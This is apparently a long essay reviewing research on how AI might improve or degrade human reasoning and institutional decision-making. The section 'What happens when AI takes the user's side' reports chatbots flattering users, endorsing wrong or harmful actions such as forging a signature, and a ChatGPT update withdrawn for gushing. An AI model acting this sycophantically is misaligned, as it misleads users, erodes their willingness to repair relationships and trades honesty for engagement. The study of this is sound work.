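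A chatbot that learns from its own users can make the problem worse, because it may treat its own past answers as new evidence. Acemoglu and colleagues modelled AI systems that gather people's beliefs and feed them back. They found that if the system updates slowly enough, its designers can weight the training data so that it improves learning in a broad range of circumstances. If it updates too quickly, essentially no weighting does this.

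### How accurate advice could reduce shared knowledge

AI could also affect how much a community learns in future. The model of knowledge collapse by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which good personal advice discourages the learning that sustains shared knowledge, depends in its basic version on four main assumptions:

- Knowledge of a particular case, such as a patient's symptoms, is useless without general knowledge, such as how the disease works.
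- People ignore what their learning adds to general knowledge when they decide how much effort to make.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- AI gives advice about particular cases but adds nothing to general knowledge.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's error. Each period, people's efforts add to it and changes in the world reduce it:

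1 / knowledge next = 1 / (knowledge now + new knowledge) + change in the world

Suppose knowledge is 5, people add 5 each period, and the change in the world is 0.1. Then 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2, and 1/0.2 = 5, so knowledge stays at 5. If AI advice halves people's effort, they add only 2.5. Knowledge falls to about 4.3 in the next period and eventually settles at about 3.9.

But effort may fall below half. Understanding one's own case is less useful when general knowledge is poor, so people have less reason to make an effort, and knowledge falls further. Whether this decline continues to zero depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond when effort becomes less rewarding. If the elasticity is 1, a 10% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by 10%. If it is 4, the same fall reduces effort by 34%.

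The model's critical value is four. Above it, a community whose knowledge falls below a certain level eventually loses all of it, and if AI advice is accurate enough, this happens to every community, however much knowledge it starts with. Below four, knowledge settles at a lower level than before. In both cases, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider a policy of limiting the accuracy of AI advice, preceded by a temporary ban if knowledge has already fallen too far.

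This policy would be hard to justify to a patient whose doctor could have had a better diagnosis. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it politically infeasible and prefer better ways of pooling knowledge that people have checked. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off, which also supports this alternative.

Kallel and El Louadi also object that Acemoglu and colleagues never estimated the elasticity of effort, which they consider the model's key unknown. This elasticity probably varies a lot between subjects. Doctors must complete years of training however good AI becomes, whereas someone fixing a computer at home can stop learning as soon as a chatbot solves the problem.

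The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge matters even more. A low elasticity prevents the downward spiral, but in the basic model general knowledge still shrinks towards zero as AI advice becomes more and more accurate. If AI adds even a little general knowledge each period, knowledge can't fall to zero. In the example above, if people stopped learning entirely but AI added 2.5 each period, knowledge would settle at about 3.9.

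Acemoglu and colleagues show this in an extension of their model. They accept that AI can create new knowledge in mathematics and other fields where software can check the result, but they think their original assumption fits better where checking is slow or costly. The danger is therefore greatest in subjects such as policy and strategy.

People can also supply the missing knowledge. Robbins wants to add older people to the model, who mainly preserve knowledge and pass it on, much as grandmothers help to raise children. They aren't trying to solve a case of their own, so good AI advice gives them no reason to stop doing this. Even a few of them would have the same effect in the model as AI that adds knowledge, and the community's knowledge would never fall to zero.

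The best evidence for the model's mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms. Programmers were presumably asking ChatGPT instead, in private chats, so later programmers could not read the answers.

As Kallel and El Louadi point out, the knowledge may have moved to private chats and company websites instead of disappearing. Programmers may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and published what they learned. If people generally used saved time this way, the model's central mechanism would fail.

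## Why individuals resist better reasoning, and how far training has changed them

AI can improve people's beliefs only if they let it. People may reject good advice because they don't want it to be right, because they don't trust whoever gave it, or because they won't make the effort to think it through.

Suppose a chatbot correctly tells three neighbours that rent control has reduced the number of flats to let in their city. One has campaigned for rent control for years and hates the idea that it backfired. Another suspects the chatbot's developer sides with landlords. The third has no strong feelings and stops reading after the first line. A long record of accurate answers might win over the suspicious neighbour, and a shorter answer might reach the indifferent one, but neither would do much to persuade the campaigner.

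### When people would rather not know

Motivated reasoning means judging information by whether it serves some goal other than accuracy. A dieter does this if he doubts the scales when his weight goes up but trusts them when it goes down.

People may resist better reasoning to stay on good terms with others. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) describes identity-protective cognition, in which people unconsciously resist evidence against the prevailing view in a group they depend on. A rancher's opinion about climate change has no measurable effect on the climate, but he may lose friends if he tells his neighbours that the scientists are right. He therefore has more to gain from agreeing with his neighbours than from being right. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher Dan Williams similarly argues that reasoning which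 looks irrational often makes social sense, because people are trying to persuade others or protect a reputation. Someone reasoning for those purposes will want an AI to supply arguments for his side.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, argues that people also enjoy some beliefs for their own sake, and indulge in them more when being wrong has smaller consequences for them. He calls this rational irrationality, as distinct from rational ignorance, the older idea that voters don't study policy because one vote hardly matters. Ignorance alone would leave people unsure, but in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay that summarises the book, Caplan points out that people who know little about immigration are often very confident about it and get angry when contradicted.

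Caplan calculates the cost to a voter of a mistaken belief as:

expected cost = *p* × *D*

Suppose Emma lives in a country with ten million voters, and it is holding a referendum on a tariff that would cost each of them $10,000. Believing that the tariff will make the country richer gives her pleasure worth $5. If the probability *p* that her vote decides the result is one in ten million, and the amount *D* she would gain from the right policy is $10,000, then the belief costs her *p* × *D*, or a tenth of a cent, on average. She comes out ahead by keeping it. If most voters do the same, the tariff passes and everyone loses $10,000.

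Emma may be sensible when she goes shopping. If she thinks foreign cars are badly made, acting on that belief could cost her thousands of dollars, so she has good reason to check it.

Caplan's most striking example is Stalin, who backed the quack biologist Trofim Lysenko while thousands of geneticists and plant scientists lost their jobs. Lysenko's bad biology mostly starved other people. Marxist philosophers also objected to modern physics, but rejecting it would have deprived Stalin of the bomb. When the political head of the Soviet atomic project asked its chief scientist whether relativity and quantum mechanics were contrary to Marxism, the scientist replied that there would be no bomb without them. Stalin apparently then called off a conference that would have started a purge of physicists.

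Caplan accepts that a series of examples doesn't prove his theory. Better evidence comes from the political scientist John Bullock and colleagues (2015), who asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions about politics. Small payments for correct answers, and for admitting ignorance, sharply reduced the gap between the two parties' answers. Some people had probably known the truth but given answers that favoured their party, so surveys may exaggerate how many people firmly hold false political beliefs.

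The calculation also changes if Emma cares about other people. If she values each other voter's money at even 1% of her own, the expected cost of her mistake rises from a tenth of a cent to about $100, far more than the $5 of pleasure. This is awkward for Caplan, because he also argues that people vote for what they think is best for society. A possible answer is that voters don't do this calculation. Emma can feel she has voted generously without checking what the tariff would do.

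### Whether better reasoners are more biased

Kahan argued that if people use reasoning to defend their group, better reasoners should defend it more effectively. In his 2013 study of 1,750 Americans, liberals and conservatives did equally well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and those with the highest scores were the most likely to judge evidence by their politics.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested whether people's politics affect how well they interpret data, using results from invented scientific studies. In one version, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 people who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of the cream's users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but the cream can look effective because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers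 presented as a study of gun control. People who were good with numbers did better than others on the skin cream version, but on gun control they had an advantage only when the right answer suited their politics.

This famous result may be wrong. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with five political topics and 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number. People who were good with numbers were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them. People were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result favoured their side, and the gap remained about 8 points after the researchers allowed for people's prior beliefs.

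Surveys do show a pattern like the one Kahan described. According to *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, the most reflective liberals are the most inclined to believe in the risks of climate change, while the most reflective conservatives are the least inclined. But reflection may not be making them more biased. Two people who have trusted different newspapers for twenty years can each reason carefully from what they have read and end up further apart.

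The dispute matters for AI because, if skill made partisans more biased, a powerful reasoning tool might drive them further apart. The newer experiment suggests that better reasoning helps even on divisive subjects. But a chatbot differs from a person's own ability to read a table, because a partisan can tell the chatbot to argue his case.

### How well people judge arguments

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much better at judging arguments than their reputation suggests. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, a summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, says people have mechanisms of "open vigilance" that guard them against harmful beliefs but let them change their minds when the evidence is good.

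An experiment in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) supports part of this. The researchers asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation supposedly from someone else. For one problem, the researchers secretly swapped the answers, so that people saw their own explanation as a stranger's and a different answer as their own.

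Just over half said afterwards that they had noticed the argument was their own. Of the rest, 56% rejected it. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% for right ones, so they weren't simply dismissing whatever they thought a stranger had said. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. In a second experiment, the rejection rate was 58%.

People also accept good arguments from others. In an earlier study, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier showed people arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, and many switched to the correct answer.

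Nobody had a political or personal reason to get these puzzles wrong, so the results are weak evidence about the rent-control campaigner. They do suggest that AI should be most useful when it disagrees with its user, because people then examine its argument properly, whereas they are likely to accept a bad argument from an AI that agrees with them.

Mercier also doubts that people believe strange things as deeply as they claim. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that an employee who catches the boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet out of fear. People who say that an all-powerful CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, however, usually say so in public without worrying that the CIA will kill them. If such a belief has little effect on what they do, correcting it may not improve their decisions much.

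Lukas Finnveden, writing for Forethought, is also fairly hopeful. He says people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. When the evidence is unclear, people can believe what they prefer and still think of themselves as honest. AI could make this harder by laying out the evidence plainly, but it could also make it easier by producing many plausible objections to any conclusion they dislike. Finnveden adds that people vary a great deal, with some almost immune to evidence and others good at finding the truth in confusing cases.

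### What happens when AI takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how flattery affects people's judgement of their own behaviour. They studied social sycophancy, which means affirming the user's actions or self-image, not just agreeing with a factual claim. An AI can flatter a user this way even while contradicting her, as when she says "I think I did something wrong" and it replies that she did what was right for her.

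The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of their replies, and the models endorsed it much more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

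Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In all four conflicts, the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with either a sycophantic or a critical model. All participants then rated, on scales of 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

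The table shows how the ratings of people who received sycophantic replies differed from those of people who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

A warm, human-sounding tone made no significant difference to either rating, so making a chatbot sound less friendly probably won't solve the problem. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received a critical reply from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

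People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic model. In the live chats, they rated its replies about half a point higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were more likely to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the experiment that varied the label, flattery had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

The experiments had no neutral comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery doing harm and how much from criticism doing good. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people may have been right to feel more justified. The study also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, not whether they made up with anyone. But in the imagined conflicts, the forum had condemned the behaviour, and the models'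 approval made people more confident that it was justified.

### What a market for answers rewards

A company that trains its AI on users' ratings, or tracks how many users come back, will tend to reward flattery. In the live chats, people rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model. If an honest chatbot kept 80% of its users each month and a flattering rival kept 90%, a similar advantage, then after a year the honest one would have 7 of every 100 original users and the flattering one 28. People's intentions predict their behaviour poorly, but even a much smaller advantage would grow over time.

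Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to fix AI sycophancy. They suggest that regulators require tests for it before a model's release, and that developers train models for users' long-term interests as well as their immediate satisfaction.

Competition does discourage some errors. A programmer whose AI praises broken code finds out when the program crashes, and may switch to a better product. Caplan's theory suggests that users will demand accuracy when mistakes lose them money or time, but will put up with flattery about politics, their own character or a quarrel with a sister, where they may never discover the mistake or someone else may suffer for it. Flattery can also put users off when it is too obvious. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT gush over almost anything. Subtler flattery, which users mistake for good judgement, is less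 likely to provoke complaints.

Competition may therefore give people excellent advice about their tax returns but leave them no wiser about tax policy.

### Whether people distrust advice from machines

Psychologists once expected distrust to be a serious obstacle. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use a computer's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes. In several experiments, people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. They then chose whether to be paid according to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasters.

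Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite and called it "algorithm appreciation". They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then change their estimates. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

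The two results are fairly consistent, since Dietvorst's participants turned against the model after seeing its errors, whereas Logg's usually knew nothing about its record. People seem to expect accuracy from machines and to judge them harshly when they make mistakes. Logg and her colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, which made them less accurate.

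Dietvorst and his colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. People often make a good AI's answers worse when they change them, but allowing small changes may be worthwhile if it gets people to use the AI at all.

What people say about a chatbot doesn't always match how much its advice affects them. In the labelling experiment by Cheng and colleagues, everyone read replies written by an AI, but some people thought the author was human. Those people trusted the author more and rated the replies about 0.6 points higher for quality on the 7-point scale. Yet the label made no significant difference to how far the advice changed people's view of the conflict. In a study of advice on social and personal problems, Robert Böhm and colleagues (2023) similarly found that people thought an author less competent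 when they knew it was an AI, but didn't rate the advice itself any lower.

Labelling text as AI-written therefore does little to protect people from bad advice, and general suspicion of AI does less than one might think to stop them accepting good advice. But the researchers in these experiments gave people the advice, and in ordinary life someone who distrusts AI may never ask for it. Distrust of a particular company can also matter more than distrust of AI in general. For example, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok.

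Chatbot errors also tend to be harder to notice than the ones that put off Dietvorst's participants, who could compare each forecast with the result. Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of a war may never learn that the answer was wrong. This may help to explain why people so often rely too much on chatbots.

### When people don't make the effort

Some people don't stop to think, even when they have nothing against the truth or the source. In Mindscape's *Gordon Pennycook on Unthinkingness, Conspiracies, and What to Do About Them* (2025), the psychologist argues that people make many errors because they are unwilling to do mental work that most could do if they tried. On this view, someone who shares a false story about a politician he dislikes may just not have asked whether it was true, rather than be protecting his identity.

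This kind of resistance should be the easiest to overcome, because checking takes less effort with AI. It can read the study behind a headline in seconds, but the user still has to want it to. The reader who told Forethought that AI would help mainly through clerical checking also thought that most of the task might be motivating people to seek accuracy. He suggested that people fall back on loyalty to their group when they feel threatened or when finding the truth becomes too hard. A flood of fakes could therefore do harm without fooling anyone, if people reasonably conclude that they can't tell what is real and stop trying.

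People in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment rejected about twice as much wrong advice when they got money and immediate feedback. So people do make more effort when they have incentives, but few get either of these when they read the news.

### What training has achieved without AI

Teachers and psychologists have tried for decades to make people reason better, and their results give some idea of how much change is realistic.

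The best evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered tournaments that the US intelligence community ran between 2011 and 2015. The project randomly assigned some volunteers to receive less than an hour of training, which covered techniques such as checking how often similar events have happened before and averaging different estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than untrained volunteers' in each of the four years.

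If untrained forecasters score 0.20, a 10% improvement brings them to 0.18, which is roughly like giving everything that happens a probability of 58% instead of 55%. The gain is small, but very good for an hour's work. The effect lasted through a season of forecasting and applied to real questions about many countries. However, the forecasters were volunteers who liked forecasting enough to do it for months, and they regularly found out whether they had been right.

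Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single training session could reduce common biases, such as looking only for evidence that supports what you already think. People either played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback or watched a half-hour video. The games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two or three months later. The video reduced each by at least 19% at both points.

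These are large effects for one session, but the tests resembled the training, and someone who has learned to spot a trick question may still make the same error at work. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) therefore gave the game to graduate business students either before or after a case in their course, without telling them the two were connected. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed their first idea. This is good evidence of transfer to a realistic decision, though it was a course exercise and nobody's life or career depended on it.

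Longer courses in critical thinking also help. Philip Abrami and colleagues (2015) combined 341 results from studies of such teaching and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a group to about the 62nd percentile. In an earlier review, Abrami and colleagues (2008) found that courses worked much better when teachers made critical thinking an explicit aim than when they taught a subject and hoped critical thinking would follow. Most studies tested students around the end of the course, so we can learn little from them about how those students reason ten years later.

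Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel (2016) estimated that students' critical thinking improves by about 0.59 standard deviations over college. Most of the studies they used had no comparison group of people who didn't go to college, so some of this gain may come from growing older.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation, attempted something closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, though with small groups rather than a whole population. It runs workshops of several days on reasoning, planning and changing habits. In its *2015 Longitudinal Study*, 135 participants completed surveys before a workshop and about a year later. They reported small to moderate improvements in areas such as life satisfaction, emotional stability and how effectively they worked. But the follow-up had no control group, so it can't show that the workshops caused the changes, and people who have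 just decided to improve their lives may well do so anyway. It also relied mainly on self-reports, and participants could feel more effective without having more accurate beliefs.

Training therefore works, but it hasn't improved reasoning on a scale that would change a society. If a tenth of adults took a course that raised their critical thinking by 0.30 standard deviations, the population average would rise by 0.03, equivalent to moving a typical adult from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The average would rise by the full 0.30 only if everyone took the course, and the people who most need it may be the least likely to enrol.

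Using AI seems to help more than training does. In both reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues, it raised people's performance by more than half a standard deviation, without months of teaching first. The tests were too different for a precise comparison, and the gains may disappear when the AI is taken away. AI could also make training much cheaper, for example by giving every student a tutor that sets forecasting questions and marks the answers. If such a tutor were as good as the courses researchers have already tested, we should expect gains of a few tenths of a standard deviation among those who used it, and a much smaller average gain across a population in which most people didn't.

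## How institutions take up or ignore better judgement

A government whose officials all reasoned well could still make bad decisions. An institution's actions depend partly on its members' beliefs, but also on who has the authority to decide, who gets blamed if things go wrong, and whether anyone has a routine for carrying out the decision. The last premise of the case for improvement, that better beliefs change decisions, is therefore harder to satisfy for institutions than for individuals.

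### Why a well-informed institution may do nothing

Imagine that an AI system correctly warns a city that an old bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing within a year. The city controls the traffic, the region pays for repairs and a heritage office has to approve any change to the structure. All three can believe the warning and still wait for one another to act. Divided authority like this can last for decades. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

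The city's chief engineer also has her career to think about. If she closes the bridge, she will annoy thousands of commuters and can never prove that it would have fallen. If she leaves it open, there is a 98% chance that nothing will happen. A written warning makes the city easier to sue if the bridge collapses, which gives her a reason to act on it but also gives the city's lawyers a reason to advise against asking for such warnings. A mayor who has told voters that the bridge is safe may prefer three vague reports to one clear probability.

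Secrecy can stop good information from reaching the person who decides. In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus describes how Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely alone, sidelining his military and policy advisers. Nobody around him had the power to contradict him, so informants, spies and senior officers each told the person above them what that person wanted to hear.

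AI might help here because it has no career to protect. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) argues that language models could advise elected assemblies better than human experts do, because they are easy to consult, cover many fields and are free of the pressure that colleagues and interest groups put on experts. He recognises that a model may bring in values of its own, and suggests having models debate one another in front of the representatives, who would remain responsible for the decision.

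This is an argument about what could work, not a test of it. An AI adviser that relied on the same false reports would have misled Putin in the same way, and a sycophantic one might have misled him further. Satellite images or opinion polls from Ukraine could have corrected some of the errors, but only if he had wanted to know.

### Seventy years of simple formulas

Institutions have had a cheap way of improving some of their judgements since long before AI chatbots. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weigh up information in their heads with formulas that give each piece of information a fixed weight. A formula for predicting how well a student will do at university might be:

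predicted grade = *a* + *b* × school rank + *c* × test score

In one study that Meehl reviewed, counsellors who had interviewed the students and read their files predicted no better than a formula that was fitted to the records of past students and used only school rank and an aptitude test. Formulas matched or beat the experts in all but one of about twenty studies.

William Grove and colleagues (2000) later reviewed 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and psychology. Formulas did clearly better in 63, experts did clearly better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a tired doctor may not. Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should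 ignore the prediction. But experts who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

When Scott Vrieze and Grove surveyed American clinical psychologists for a 2009 paper, nearly all said they still made predictions using their own judgement, and only about a third said they used formulas. Lenders adopted formulas faster. The company Fair Isaac sold its first credit-scoring system in 1958. Perhaps this is because a bank loses money when it misjudges a borrower, while a psychologist who misjudges a patient may never find out.

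Formulas have since spread much further. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a list of about 50 ways software is used to make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do. The predictions include whether a defendant will reoffend and whether a child is at risk of mistreatment. Most of these tools use decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression, the technique behind formulas like the one above.

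An institution can also adopt a formula and make little use of it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when judges in Virginia began to see a score estimating each offender's risk of committing another crime. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young offenders, who are especially likely to reoffend. This leniency may reflect a value judgement that young people deserve a second chance, rather than a refusal to accept a better prediction.

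### When cities ignore their own experiments

Between 2015 and 2019, 30 American cities ran 73 randomised trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Most of the trials tested a letter or an email. One city, for example, sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then counted how many paid within three months. On average, the new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from 15% to about 17%.

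DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, asked every department involved in 73 trials what it had done since its trial. The cities kept using the new version after only 20 of the trials (27%). The table shows how this rate varied.

| Type of trial | New version still in use |
|---|---:|
| Significant improvement | 30% |
| Improvement, but not significant | 25% |
| New version did worse | 25% |
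| Largest third of effects | 38% |
| Smallest third of effects | 17% |
| City's contact for the trial still works there | 33% |
| City's contact has left | 19% |
| Changed a letter or email the city already sent | 67% |
| Created a new letter or email | 12% |

Cities were almost as likely to keep a version that had done worse as one that had clearly worked. They were somewhat more likely to keep versions with larger effects, but that difference could be due to chance. By far the best predictor of whether a city kept a version was whether it had already been sending something similar. DellaVigna and colleagues asked researchers and behavioural specialists to guess the results, and they expected this to make a difference of 11 percentage points. The actual difference was 55 points.

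DellaVigna and colleagues put the gap down mainly to organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every month, someone only has to change the wording. If the letter was created for the trial, someone has to decide to send it again, find staff to do it and make it part of their job. When cities didn't keep a new letter, they nearly always sent nothing. Money doesn't explain the gap, which was similar for emails that cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run don't seem to explain it either, because the same gap appeared between trials within a single city.

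The researchers also asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes. Employees ranked more priority from their leaders near the top, ahead of funding, staff and training. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders as the least helpful. This is a problem for the improvement claim, because better evidence is the most obvious thing AI can offer. AI might do more good by setting up the mailing, the step where most of the adoptions failed, though someone senior would still have to want the change.

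If the cities had kept every version that worked, they would have improved their target outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points, but they gained only about 0.89. These were easy cases, because the changes were cheap, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and officials had helped design the trials and dealt with political objections beforehand. If a city can't keep a change as small as a better letter about parking fines, it may well struggle to adopt a better housing policy.

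Adoption rates have been higher in some other institutions. DellaVigna and colleagues cite two studies. In one, China tried out 633 policies regionally and rolled out 54% of them nationally. In the other, Indian textile plants were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had recommended nine years earlier. The kinds of change are too different to rank the institutions, but institutions clearly don't, as a rule, ignore evidence completely.

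### When evidence changed what mayors did

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian local governments. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see the results of a study, and on average they moved their estimates towards its findings. They gave more weight to larger studies and showed little sign of dismissing bad news, though about a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

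The second experiment tracked real policies. At a convention for new mayors, the researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. When the researchers contacted the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

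That means around 33 more municipalities sent the letters because 334 mayors each attended a 45-minute talk. This is an impressive effect for a short talk, and direct evidence against the view that politicians ignore research. But for about nine in ten of the mayors who came, the talk made no difference to the policy, either because they already had it or because they still didn't adopt it.

The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, and the invitation came from an organisation that mayors trusted. Hjort and colleagues also point out that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

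The Brazilian and American results are broadly consistent. Many of the mayors apparently didn't know how well the letters worked, so telling them helped, whereas the American cities had run the trials themselves and were mostly held back by something else. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session seemed to have more effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message. So AI should help most where an institution lacks information and already has a way of using it.

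### Why organisations dropped prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on what will happen. A contract might pay $1 if a new product is ready by September and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 20 cents, the traders collectively think there is about a 20% chance the product will be on time. Companies can run such a market among their employees, who often know things that management doesn't.

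Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third company, and found that the markets were more accurate than the companies' own expert forecasts. Their mean squared error was up to 25% lower, which means the typical error was up to 13% smaller. Yet most companies that tried internal markets stopped using them.

Part of the problem was practical, because questions precise enough to settle and important enough to affect a decision take work to write, and a market with few traders gives poor prices. But the economist Robin Hanson, who helped to develop the idea, also blames managers' interest in staying vague. A manager who has promised a product for September doesn't want a public market price that implies a 20% chance of meeting that date, because if the product is late, she can no longer say that nobody expected the delay.

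American intelligence agencies had similar trouble. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. The agencies later ran a market for their own staff on a classified network, from 2010 to 2020, but it never became a normal part of their analysis. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz attributed much of this failure to bureaucratic obstacles. The British government ran a different kind of forecasting platform, called Cosmic Bazaar. In 2021 *The Economist* reported that 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had used it.

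Outside organisations, prediction markets grew this year from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). Traders on public markets get paid for being right, whether or not anyone in authority likes the price. Officials can now look up good forecasts on many subjects for free, but they have no more reason than before to act on them.

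### The argument that change takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but over decades. They distinguish four steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to make the most of them. Faster invention does little to speed up the last step.

Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first, and the benefits didn't clearly show up in productivity until almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. The large gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

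They also argue that the number of people who have tried AI is a poor measure of how much difference it has made. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a survey the newsletter cites, the share of doctors who used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. AI use has grown a great deal since then, so these figures don't show how quickly organisations are changing now.

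Institutions can also be right to adopt a new tool slowly. One widely used program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged were ones doctors already suspected. A hospital that waited for independent tests showed better judgement than one that bought the program at once.

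In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) restated the argument and announced a research organisation to study these obstacles. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. If AI designs drugs faster, for instance, companies will still need years to test them on patients. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether regulators could speed up trials without making them less safe. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

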